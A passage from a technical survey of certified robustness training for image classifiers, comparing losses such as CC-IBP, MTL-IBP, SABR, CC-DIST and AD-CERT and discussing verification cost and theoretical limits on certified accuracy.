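|---|---|---|
| Attack only | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| SABR, λ = 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| CC-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.1 | 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.524 |
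| SABR, λ = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| IBP | −0.5 | 0.974 |

De Palma calls a loss *expressive* if it equals the attack loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously between them. CC-IBP and MTL-IBP meet this definition, as does SABR with λ in place of α.

For the same α, the MTL-IBP loss is always at least as high as the CC-IBP loss because cross-entropy is convex. The difference can be large when the IBP bound is very loose. Suppose α is 0.01, the correct class leads by 6 under attack, and the IBP lower bound on that lead is −100. CC-IBP mixes these into a lead of 4.94, which gives a loss of 0.007 and a very small gradient for tightening the bound. The MTL-IBP loss is about 1.00, and its gradient with respect to the bound is 140 times larger.

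The choice of formula seems to matter little in practice. De Palma trained CNN7 with three expressive losses and with IBP-R, which adds a penalty on unstable ReLUs to the attack loss. For a unit whose input lies between l and u, the penalty is proportional to u|l|, twice the area of the triangle that a linear relaxation puts around the ReLU. The table gives averages over four to six runs, in percent.

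| Loss | CIFAR-10, 2/255: standard | CIFAR-10, 2/255: certified | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: standard | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.38 | 63.54 | 41.13 | 26.46 |
| CC-IBP | 79.83 | 63.51 | 41.31 | 26.45 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 | 63.21 | 41.20 | 26.37 |
| IBP-R | 79.55 | 60.84 | 41.10 | 25.95 |

The three expressive losses are within half a point of each other in every column. IBP-R has similar standard accuracy, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is almost three points lower.

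These implementations don't always follow the formulas exactly. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma runs the attack over a radius of 2.1 times ε. In the toy network, an attack over a radius of 2.1 instead of 1 would give a lead of −0.6 and a loss of 1.04, which is higher than the IBP loss at ε = 1. The mixture would then no longer lie between the true attack loss and the IBP loss.

### A different radius for each input

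All these methods train every input at the same radius, even inputs that are too close to another class to be robust at that radius. In the toy network, the input 1.2 is 0.3 from the decision boundary, so its margin at ε = 1 is −0.7. Lowering the loss on this input pushes the boundary towards inputs of the other class.

*Adaptive Certified Training* instead gives each input its own radius, based on how far the network can currently certify it. For the input 1.2, that radius is about 0.3, so the loss no longer includes points that the network assigns to the other class. EMMA, the loss for Lipschitz networks described earlier, similarly limits the radius for each rival to what is currently certified. The drawback is that training on an input with a small radius does little to make the network robust at the larger ε used to measure certified accuracy.

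### The verifier has to supply the proof

A plain IBP loss below log 2 proves that a training example is robust. A low value of the newer losses does not prove this, because they rely on an attack that may miss the worst point. In the toy network at ε = 2, an attack stuck at x = 0 finds a lead of 1.5, while the IBP lower bound on the lead is −2.5. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP combines these values into a lead of 1.1, even though the network is not robust.

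Networks trained with CC-IBP or MTL-IBP have to be certified by a verifier after training. A low training loss would prove robustness if the attack always found the worst point, because the loss would then be an upper bound on the true worst-case loss, but nobody can guarantee that for a large network. IBP is usually too loose to certify these networks, as it was for the MTL-IBP network in CTBENCH, so the evaluator needs a complete verifier.

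Melis and colleagues save time by running an attack first, then IBP, CROWN and a refined version of CROWN. They start branch and bound only if all of these leave the image undecided. The table gives their times for networks trained with AD-CERT, on part of an A100 GPU.

| Benchmark | Training (hours) | Verification (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.1 | 14.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7.4 | 72.5 |
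| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4.4 | 9.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 24.9 | 42.8 |

Verification on CIFAR-10 is much faster at 8/255 than at 2/255. One reason is that the attack succeeds on more images at the larger radius, which leaves fewer to verify. Another is that the network at 8/255 was trained with an IBP weight 50 times larger, which should make its bounds tighter.

At a radius of 2/255, verification takes an average of 26 seconds per test image. De Palma acknowledges that branch and bound is too slow to certify each new input in real time. A network with 65% certified accuracy on a test set may therefore have no certificate for a new image when a decision is due. An IBP-trained network has lower certified accuracy at this radius, but most of its certificates take about as long to compute as two ordinary runs of the network.

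Kaulen and colleagues recommend that future methods aim for networks that take little computation to verify, instead of certifying more images by allowing ever more time. They found that a limit of 250 seconds per image was enough to preserve the Pareto fronts on Tiny ImageNet.

### Which settings matter most

Kaulen and colleagues used the trials from their search to estimate how much of the variation in accuracy came from each setting. Four kinds of setting were especially important:

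- **The clean-loss weight κ.** This was among the most important settings for IBP and CROWN-IBP on every benchmark. Later papers had dropped the gradual shift from clean to certified loss, but Kaulen and colleagues found that the best networks needed it. These networks often kept more weight on the clean loss and had longer warm-up and ramp-up phases.
- **The SABR box size λ.** Larger boxes favour certified accuracy and smaller ones favour standard accuracy.
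- **The IBP weight α.** In MTL-IBP, it plays the same role as λ in SABR.
- **The training radius.** Training at a radius larger than the one used for evaluation often raised certified accuracy. For MNIST at 0.1, for example, Melis and colleagues train AD-CERT at 0.2.

The attack settings also mattered for SABR and MTL-IBP, and the settings' effects depended on each other. For example, longer ramp-up phases helped SABR on CIFAR-10, but shorter ones helped on Tiny ImageNet. Changing only α or λ may therefore miss the best trade-offs.

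The final mix of CROWN-IBP and IBP bounds also mattered for CROWN-IBP training on CIFAR-10. The best networks at radius 2/255 kept a large share of the tighter CROWN-IBP bounds until the end of training, while the best at 8/255 used almost none. This is consistent with the earlier finding that tighter bounds help mainly at small radii.

The best IBP weight also depends strongly on the radius. Melis and colleagues use α = 0.5 for MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but only 0.01 for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 0.005 for Tiny ImageNet. At the larger radii, the IBP term therefore gets half the weight in the loss, which helps explain why the newer methods have so little advantage over IBP there.

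### When the IBP weight is too low

Lowering the IBP weight can raise both standard and certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT on Tiny ImageNet with eight weights between 0.05 and 0.0005. As the weight fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, because the network became robust on more images and the verifier could still prove robustness for most of them. Below a certain weight, certified accuracy fell sharply.

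The fall in certified accuracy reflects what the verifier can prove, since accuracy under attack was still rising. De Palma could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 for an adversarially trained network, whose training loss has no IBP term.

Raising the weight α above the value with the highest certified accuracy lowers both accuracies, so there is no reason to do it. Reducing α slightly below that value raises standard accuracy but lowers certified accuracy. When De Palma reduced α from 0.005 to 0.003 for CC-DIST on Tiny ImageNet, standard accuracy rose from 43.78% to 44.08% and certified accuracy fell from 27.88% to 27.40%.

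Finding this region is slow if every trial needs complete verification. Melis and colleagues therefore adjusted α partly by tracking the share of unstable ReLUs and the share of images that IBP alone could certify. Both measures are quick to compute and show whether the IBP term is too strong or too weak.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

In CC-DIST and AD-CERT, the adversarially trained teacher receives the unperturbed image, while the student, which is the network being trained for certification, receives the attacked version. The student therefore learns to give the same answer despite the perturbation.

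CC-DIST compares features, which are the values that enter the last layer. For each feature j, it mixes the student's value under attack with the student's IBP bounds, using the same α as CC-IBP. This gives an interval from l_j to u_j. If t_j is the teacher's value, the loss is

L_CC-DIST = L_CC + β Σ max[ (l_j − t_j)², (u_j − t_j)² ]

The penalty for each feature is the squared distance from the teacher's value to the farther end of the student's interval. Suppose the toy network is both teacher and student, and its two hidden units are the features. At x = 0, the teacher's features are both 0. The attack finds x = 1, where the student's features are 1 and 0, while IBP bounds each feature between 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the mixed intervals run from 0.9 to 1 and from 0 to 0.1, so the penalties sum to 1² + 0.1² = 1.01. The sum would be 1 with the attack alone and 2 with IBP alone.

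De Palma compared CC-DIST with CC-IBP over six runs. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the teacher raised average standard accuracy by 1.76 points and certified accuracy by 0.92 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the gains were 2.55 and 1.16 points. At 8/255, standard accuracy rose by 1.05 points, but the change in certified accuracy was too small to distinguish from random variation.

AD-CERT compares the final predictions instead. It converts the logits into class probabilities and measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only if they are equal:

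L_AD-CERT = (1 − α) KL( teacher on x, student on attacked x ) + α L_IBP

The KL term replaces the attack loss in MTL-IBP. The attack loss keeps falling as the correct class's lead grows, so minimizing it always favors a larger lead. The KL term instead has a finite target for the lead, set by a teacher model. If the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 90% and the only other class 10%, the target lead is log 9, or about 2.2.

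In the toy network, the lead at x = 0 is 1.5, so as a teacher it gives the correct class a probability of 82%. The student's lead under attack is 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%. The gradient that increases the student's lead is proportional to the gap between the student's probability and the target. This gap is 0.20 when the target is the teacher's 82% and 0.38 when it is the usual 100%. Melis and colleagues suggest that the lower target makes the loss smoother.

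Both methods depend on using a robust teacher and showing the student attacked images. When De Palma replaced the CC-DIST teacher with an ordinarily trained network, certified accuracy at 2/255 fell from 64.60% to 62.52%, below that of CC-IBP without a teacher. Melis and colleagues tested the teaching step without an IBP term. A student that matched a robust teacher only on unperturbed images reached 30.72% accuracy under attack at 2/255, compared with 72.41% for the teacher. Matching the teacher on attacked images raised the student's accuracy under attack to 73.62%.

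### AD-CERT compared with CC-DIST

Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and CC-DIST with the same code, teacher, settings and verifier. The table gives AD-CERT's accuracy minus CC-DIST's, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Standard | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | −1.83 | −1.59 | +5.40 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | −0.83 | +0.77 | +1.05 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | −2.41 | −1.98 | +4.11 |

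At the two smaller radii, CC-DIST is more accurate under attack than AD-CERT but has lower certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the verifier left 10.17% of images undecided for CC-DIST, compared with 3.18% for AD-CERT. The CC-DIST network may therefore be at least as robust but much harder to verify.

The settings may also have favoured AD-CERT, since Melis and colleagues chose them for that method. They acknowledge that more tuning could help CC-DIST. In De Palma's own experiments, CC-DIST reached a certified accuracy of 64.60% at 2/255, almost five points more than in the controlled comparison. Against the best published CC-DIST results, AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy shrinks to between 0.3 and 0.5 points on all three benchmarks, while its standard accuracy is 1.4 to 3.7 points lower. So the two methods may be at different points on a similar trade-off.

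De Palma also tested one way of matching the teacher's outputs, which gave lower certified accuracy than matching features, by 0.95 points at 2/255 and 0.32 points at 8/255. His version included IBP bounds in the comparison with the teacher, whereas AD-CERT uses only the attacked image. The papers therefore don't contradict each other, but they don't show that matching outputs is generally better than matching features.

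The evidence for AD-CERT is strongest at 8/255. Melis and colleagues repeated the comparison there with four teachers, and AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 0.8 to 1.5 points higher each time. Over three random seeds, it averaged 35.78%, compared with 34.68% for CC-DIST and 35.05% for MTL-IBP.

SortNet, whose architecture has a built-in ℓ∞ guarantee, still outperforms ReLU networks at this radius. Its certified accuracy is 40.39% and its standard accuracy is 54.84%, compared with 35.84% and 53.69% for the best AD-CERT network. At 2/255, however, SortNet's certified accuracy is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

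## How much of the gap is unavoidable?

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best CNN7 in the comparisons above has a certified accuracy of 66%, about 25 points below the standard accuracy of an ordinary network. Some of this loss could come from the data, if images of different classes lie so close together that no classifier can separate them robustly. Some could come from the bounding method, if it can't produce tight enough bounds for any network. The rest would come from the network and training set, and more capacity or more images could recover it.

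*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) splits the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs the network classifies incorrectly, and the boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but not robustly. A limit in the data could raise either part.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

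Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a two-class task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and very robust. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time, and many weak features, which are almost pure noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other.

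One weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.87% of the time. An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.06 can move every weak feature towards the other class. This shifts the average from 0.03 to −0.03, and accuracy falls to 0.13%. The same attack can't change the sign of the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

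Tsipras and colleagues proved that mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid the conflict. If the strong feature is correct with probability p, a classifier with standard accuracy 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, a classifier with 99% standard accuracy can be robust on at most 19% of inputs, and one with 96% standard accuracy can be robust on at most 76%.

In the proof, an attacked class +1 input with a correct strong feature has the same distribution as an unattacked class −1 input with a wrong one, so a classifier that is right about one is wrong about the other. Wrong strong features occur in 5% of inputs. A classifier with 1% error on unattacked inputs must get at least 80% of these right, so under attack it gets at most 20% of the other 95% right, which is 19% of all inputs. Attacked inputs with a wrong strong feature can't raise this limit, because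 they look like typical unattacked inputs of the other class.

More training data doesn't help, because the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly. But the conflict doesn't have to produce a gap between standard and robust accuracy. The classifier that uses only the strong feature has no gap, although its standard accuracy is about five points lower than it could be without robustness.

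### How far apart are the classes?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that standard image datasets don't force such a conflict. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. The table gives the smallest distances, with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1. Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of ImageNet's classes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

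| Dataset | Smallest distance, test to training | Smallest distance, training to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

The balls of radius ε around two images don't overlap if the images are more than 2ε apart. Images from different classes are at least this far apart in every dataset in the table, once a few duplicates and very noisy images are set aside. On CIFAR-10, the radius could rise to about 27/255 before any two balls from different classes touched. On MNIST, such balls don't touch even at the larger radius of 0.3.

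Yang and colleagues proved that if all possible inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. It assigns each input to the class with the closest member. A perturbation smaller than r leaves the input less than r from its own class and more than r from every other class, so the prediction can't change. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods rather than from the data.

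The theorem is about all possible images, but the measurements cover only those in each dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that close pairs must be rare if none appear in the test sets.

A sample from the task of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. Two of its inputs differ in 10,000 noisy features, and among 50,000 inputs even the closest pair from different classes would typically be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, well above the threshold 2ε = 0.12. Yet no classifier can be 99% accurate on new inputs from this task and robust on more than 19% of them. Separation therefore shows that a network could be accurate and robust on the recorded images, but not that the same is possible on new ones.

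### The Bayes-error cap

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to calculate the limit for whole distributions. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier can have on a task. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class, as with a blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog. Zhang and Sun point out that people who relabelled CIFAR-10 disagreed about more than a third of the images.

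Robustness requires the neighbourhood of each input to share its label. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each input evenly over the ball around it, which smooths the distribution of each class. They prove that smoothing never lowers the Bayes error. On Moons, a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, smoothing with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raised this error from 8.54% to 9.24%. On a second synthetic dataset, it rose from 5.39% to 9.66%.

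Zhang and Sun calculate a cap on certified accuracy by subtracting two quantities from 100%. The first is the share of smoothed inputs within ε of the boundary between the smoothed classes. The second is the chance, away from the boundary, that an input belongs to a class other than the most likely one. For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the cap is 67.49%, which they say applies to any classifier.

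Most of the loss comes from the perturbations. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at no more than 5.2%, which alone would allow an accuracy of almost 95%. Accounting for perturbations smooths the classes and excludes inputs near the boundary, which lowers that limit by about 27 points.

The CIFAR-10 figure depends on an estimate of the probability distribution of images in each class. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which spreads probability around each known image and adds up the results. In 3,072 dimensions, a few thousand images per class cover almost none of the space, so the estimated overlap between classes depends heavily on the shape and width of that spread. The closest recorded images from different classes are 0.212 apart, more than 13 times 2ε at this radius. On Moons, where Zhang and Sun knew the distribution exactly, the cap was 85.72% and a certified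 network reached 84.24%.

The formula can also give a cap that is too low even when we know the distribution exactly, because it in effect applies the perturbation twice. Suppose class A is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 2 to 3, with ε = 0.4. A boundary at 1.5 is at least 0.5 from every input, so the classifier is 100% accurate and 100% robust. Smoothing extends A up to 1.4 and B down to 1.6. The formula then excludes everything between 1.2 and 1.8, which contains 2.5% of the smoothed inputs but none of the original ones, and gives a cap of 97.5%.

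### Have any networks exceeded the cap?

No certified result discussed so far is above the 67.49% cap. AD-CERT's certified accuracy at 2/255 is 65.08%, 2.41 points below the cap, and the best MTL-IBP network is about one point closer.

Some accuracies measured under attack exceed the cap. Mao and colleagues measured 72.41% for PGD training. Melis and colleagues measured 68.39% for AD-CERT, and 73.62% for a student trained on a teacher's outputs without any IBP loss. These figures cast doubt on the cap but don't refute it, because accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If the cap is right, the attack on the PGD-trained network must have missed adversarial examples for at least 4.9% of the test images. Nobody can rule this out, since the verifier can't certify that network.

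For AD-CERT, the cap would hold with far fewer non-robust images that the attack missed. The attack and the verifier leave 3.31% of the images undecided, and the cap holds if the network is not robust on about a quarter of them.

A network with a certified accuracy clearly above 67.49% would refute the cap, because certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy. With 10,000 test images, chance can shift the result by about half a point in either direction, so 68% would be weak evidence against the cap and 70% would be strong. Zhang and Sun count any extra training data as part of the distribution, so the cap would have to be recalculated for a network trained with additional images.

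### What interval bounds can express

In the earlier example with inputs −3, 0 and 3, the data are perfectly separated, but no setting of the two trainable parameters let IBP certify all three inputs at ε = 1. This limit came from the network rather than from IBP, because a small change to the network removes it. We make the hidden units ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(−x − 1), and set class A's lead to 0.5 minus their sum. Around 0, both units are always off, so IBP gives a lead of exactly 0.5. Around 3, the first unit is at least 1, so class B leads by at least 0.5, and the same holds around −3 by symmetry.

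Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved more general limits in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*. Their main theorem is that, for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. But the specification can depend on the network, so the theorem doesn't imply that any particular dataset is impossible to certify.

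Their second theorem covers only networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there are sets of points at least 2 apart that no such network, however wide, can classify with interval certificates.

Four points are enough to show this at ε = 0.5. Let (0, 0) and (2, 2) belong to class A, and (0, 2) and (2, 0) to class B. The boxes around them are a distance of 1 apart. Each hidden unit's contribution to class A's lead over class B depends only on one weighted sum of the two coordinates, and it either never falls or never rises as that sum grows.

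Suppose a unit's contribution never falls as x₁ + x₂ rises. The lowest sums in the two A boxes are −1 and 3, and the highest sum in each B box is 3, so the unit's lowest contributions for A add up to no more than its highest contributions for B. The same is true for every other weighted sum and for contributions that fall. Across all the units, then, IBP's lower bounds on the lead for the two A points can't total more than its upper bounds for the two B points. Certifying all four points would require the first total to be positive and the second negative, so IBP can't certify them all.

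A second hidden layer solves the problem, and the same construction works for any finite dataset in which images of different classes are more than 2ε apart. For each stored image p, the first layer computes how far the input lies outside p's box:

D_p(x) = Σ_j [ ReLU(x_j − p_j − ε) + ReLU(p_j − x_j − ε) ]

Inside p's own box, every term is zero. If q is an image of another class at least s > 2ε away from p, some coordinate makes D_p at least s − 2ε throughout q's box. The second layer computes ReLU(1 − D_p/(s − 2ε)), which is 1 on p's box and 0 on q's. Each class's logit is the sum of these values over its stored images. IBP therefore proves that, on every stored image's box, the correct class's logit is at least 1 higher than any other.

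With the separation that Yang and colleagues measured, such a network could have 100% certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images at 8/255 using only IBP, but it would need about 307 million units in its first layer. It would also be nearly useless on new images, because an image far from all the stored ones gets a logit of zero for every class. IBP can therefore certify a network on this entire training set, but it is hard to find one that also works on new images.

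### Linear and multi-neuron relaxations

Tighter relaxations can represent more functions exactly, but they also have limits. The larger of two inputs a and b can be written as b + ReLU(a − b). If both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the larger is at most 1. The tightest relaxation of the single ReLU allows an output of up to (a − b + 1)/2, so at a = b = 1 the bound on the larger input is 1.5. A network whose lead is 1.25 minus the larger input has a true margin of 0.25, but the relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.25.

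Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) showed in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* that some simple functions of several inputs, such as the maximum of two inputs, have no ReLU network that can be bounded exactly on every box, even with the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. Rewriting the network therefore can't always make the bounds exact. Certification may still be possible, since it requires only a positive bound.

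A multi-neuron relaxation constrains several ReLUs jointly. In the example, b is never negative, so ReLU(b) = b and ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) equals the larger input, which is at most 1. Adding this joint constraint makes the bound exact and proves the margin of 0.25. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2025) proved that multi-neuron relaxations can exactly bound a suitable network that computes the maximum of any number of inputs. They also showed that, for general networks, these relaxations remain incomplete unless the verifier also restructures the network or splits the input region.

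MN-BaB, the verifier used in CTBENCH, combines multi-neuron constraints with branch and bound. These techniques reduce the number of cases a verifier leaves undecided, but using them in training would cause the same memory and optimisation problems as other tight bounds.

### When relaxation training fails on separable data

De Bartolomeis and colleagues tested whether training with relaxations finds the accurate, robust networks that exist. They compared four relaxations with adversarial training and measured robustness with AutoAttack, a strong combination of attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best relaxation had a standard error up to 25 percentage points higher than adversarial training and a robust error up to 15 points higher. On Tiny ImageNet, the differences were up to 35 and 20 points. On MNIST with ℓ∞ perturbations, the best relaxation had a lower robust error than adversarial training.

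These experiments didn't include SABR or MTL-IBP. In CTBENCH, MTL-IBP's standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is about 10 points below that of PGD training, and its accuracy under attack is about 5 points lower. The architectures differ, but the newer losses seem to have closed part of the gap.

To find its causes, De Bartolomeis and colleagues used a synthetic dataset with two classes, each on a sphere around the same centre. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units on 500 points in ten dimensions, using DeepZ's relaxation. Three properties made the difference between relaxation training and adversarial training larger:

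- **The radius.** The differences in standard and robust error both grew steadily with ε, on the spheres and on CIFAR-10.
- **The direction of the perturbations.** They let the attacker move an input only along a fixed number of random directions at right angles to each other. With more directions, the attacker can move more directly towards the decision boundary. At the same ε, the differences grew to as much as 25 points of standard error and 45 points of robust error on the spheres, and to 15 and 5 points on CIFAR-10.
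- **The data's own margin.** This is the smallest distance between inputs of different classes, not a lead between logits. Bringing the spheres closer together increased the differences to as much as 30 and 35 points.

In the direction experiment, relaxation training failed to find a good solution even though one existed. The spheres were 20 apart and ε was 5, so a boundary halfway between them would be 10 from every input and perfectly robust. Missed attacks can't easily explain the failures, because De Bartolomeis and colleagues could search every permitted direction for the worst perturbation.

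They attribute all three effects to unstable ReLUs. This explanation fits the results for larger radii, but the evidence on the data's margin comes only from the spheres, since nobody can move CIFAR-10's classes apart without changing anything else.

### Wider networks and more training data

If the network is too small, a larger one should improve both accuracies. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work recommending wider rather than deeper networks for IBP-based training. This fits the finding that IBP's tightness at initialisation falls exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

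All three of the wider MTL-IBP networks in VNN-COMP 2026 had slightly higher standard accuracy than the standard CNN7, but certified accuracy rose only on Tiny ImageNet, by about half a point. Certified accuracy fell on CIFAR-10, although at 2/255 the undecided images could account for the drop. Width alone doesn't seem to remove the gap, at least with current training and verification.

Training data seems to have a larger effect. With synthetic images and a larger network, LipNeXt gained 8.5 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. Standard accuracy rose by 7.7 points, so the gap barely shrank. The larger network accounts for an unknown part of both gains.

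*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which uses 1-Lipschitz networks and certified accuracy, also stresses the amount of training data and argues that the difficulty is learning robust classifiers that generalise. Yang and colleagues found the same problem in adversarial training, where the most robust methods were much more accurate on training images than on test images. Adding dropout (randomly switching off units during training) to two of these methods narrowed that difference and improved both standard and adversarial test accuracy.

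Robust training may lower standard accuracy even when more data is available. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on different numbers of images and found that adversarial training could improve standard accuracy when images were scarce, especially on MNIST, but ordinary training overtook it as the training set grew. Extra images can therefore make a robust network more accurate while improving an ordinary network even more.
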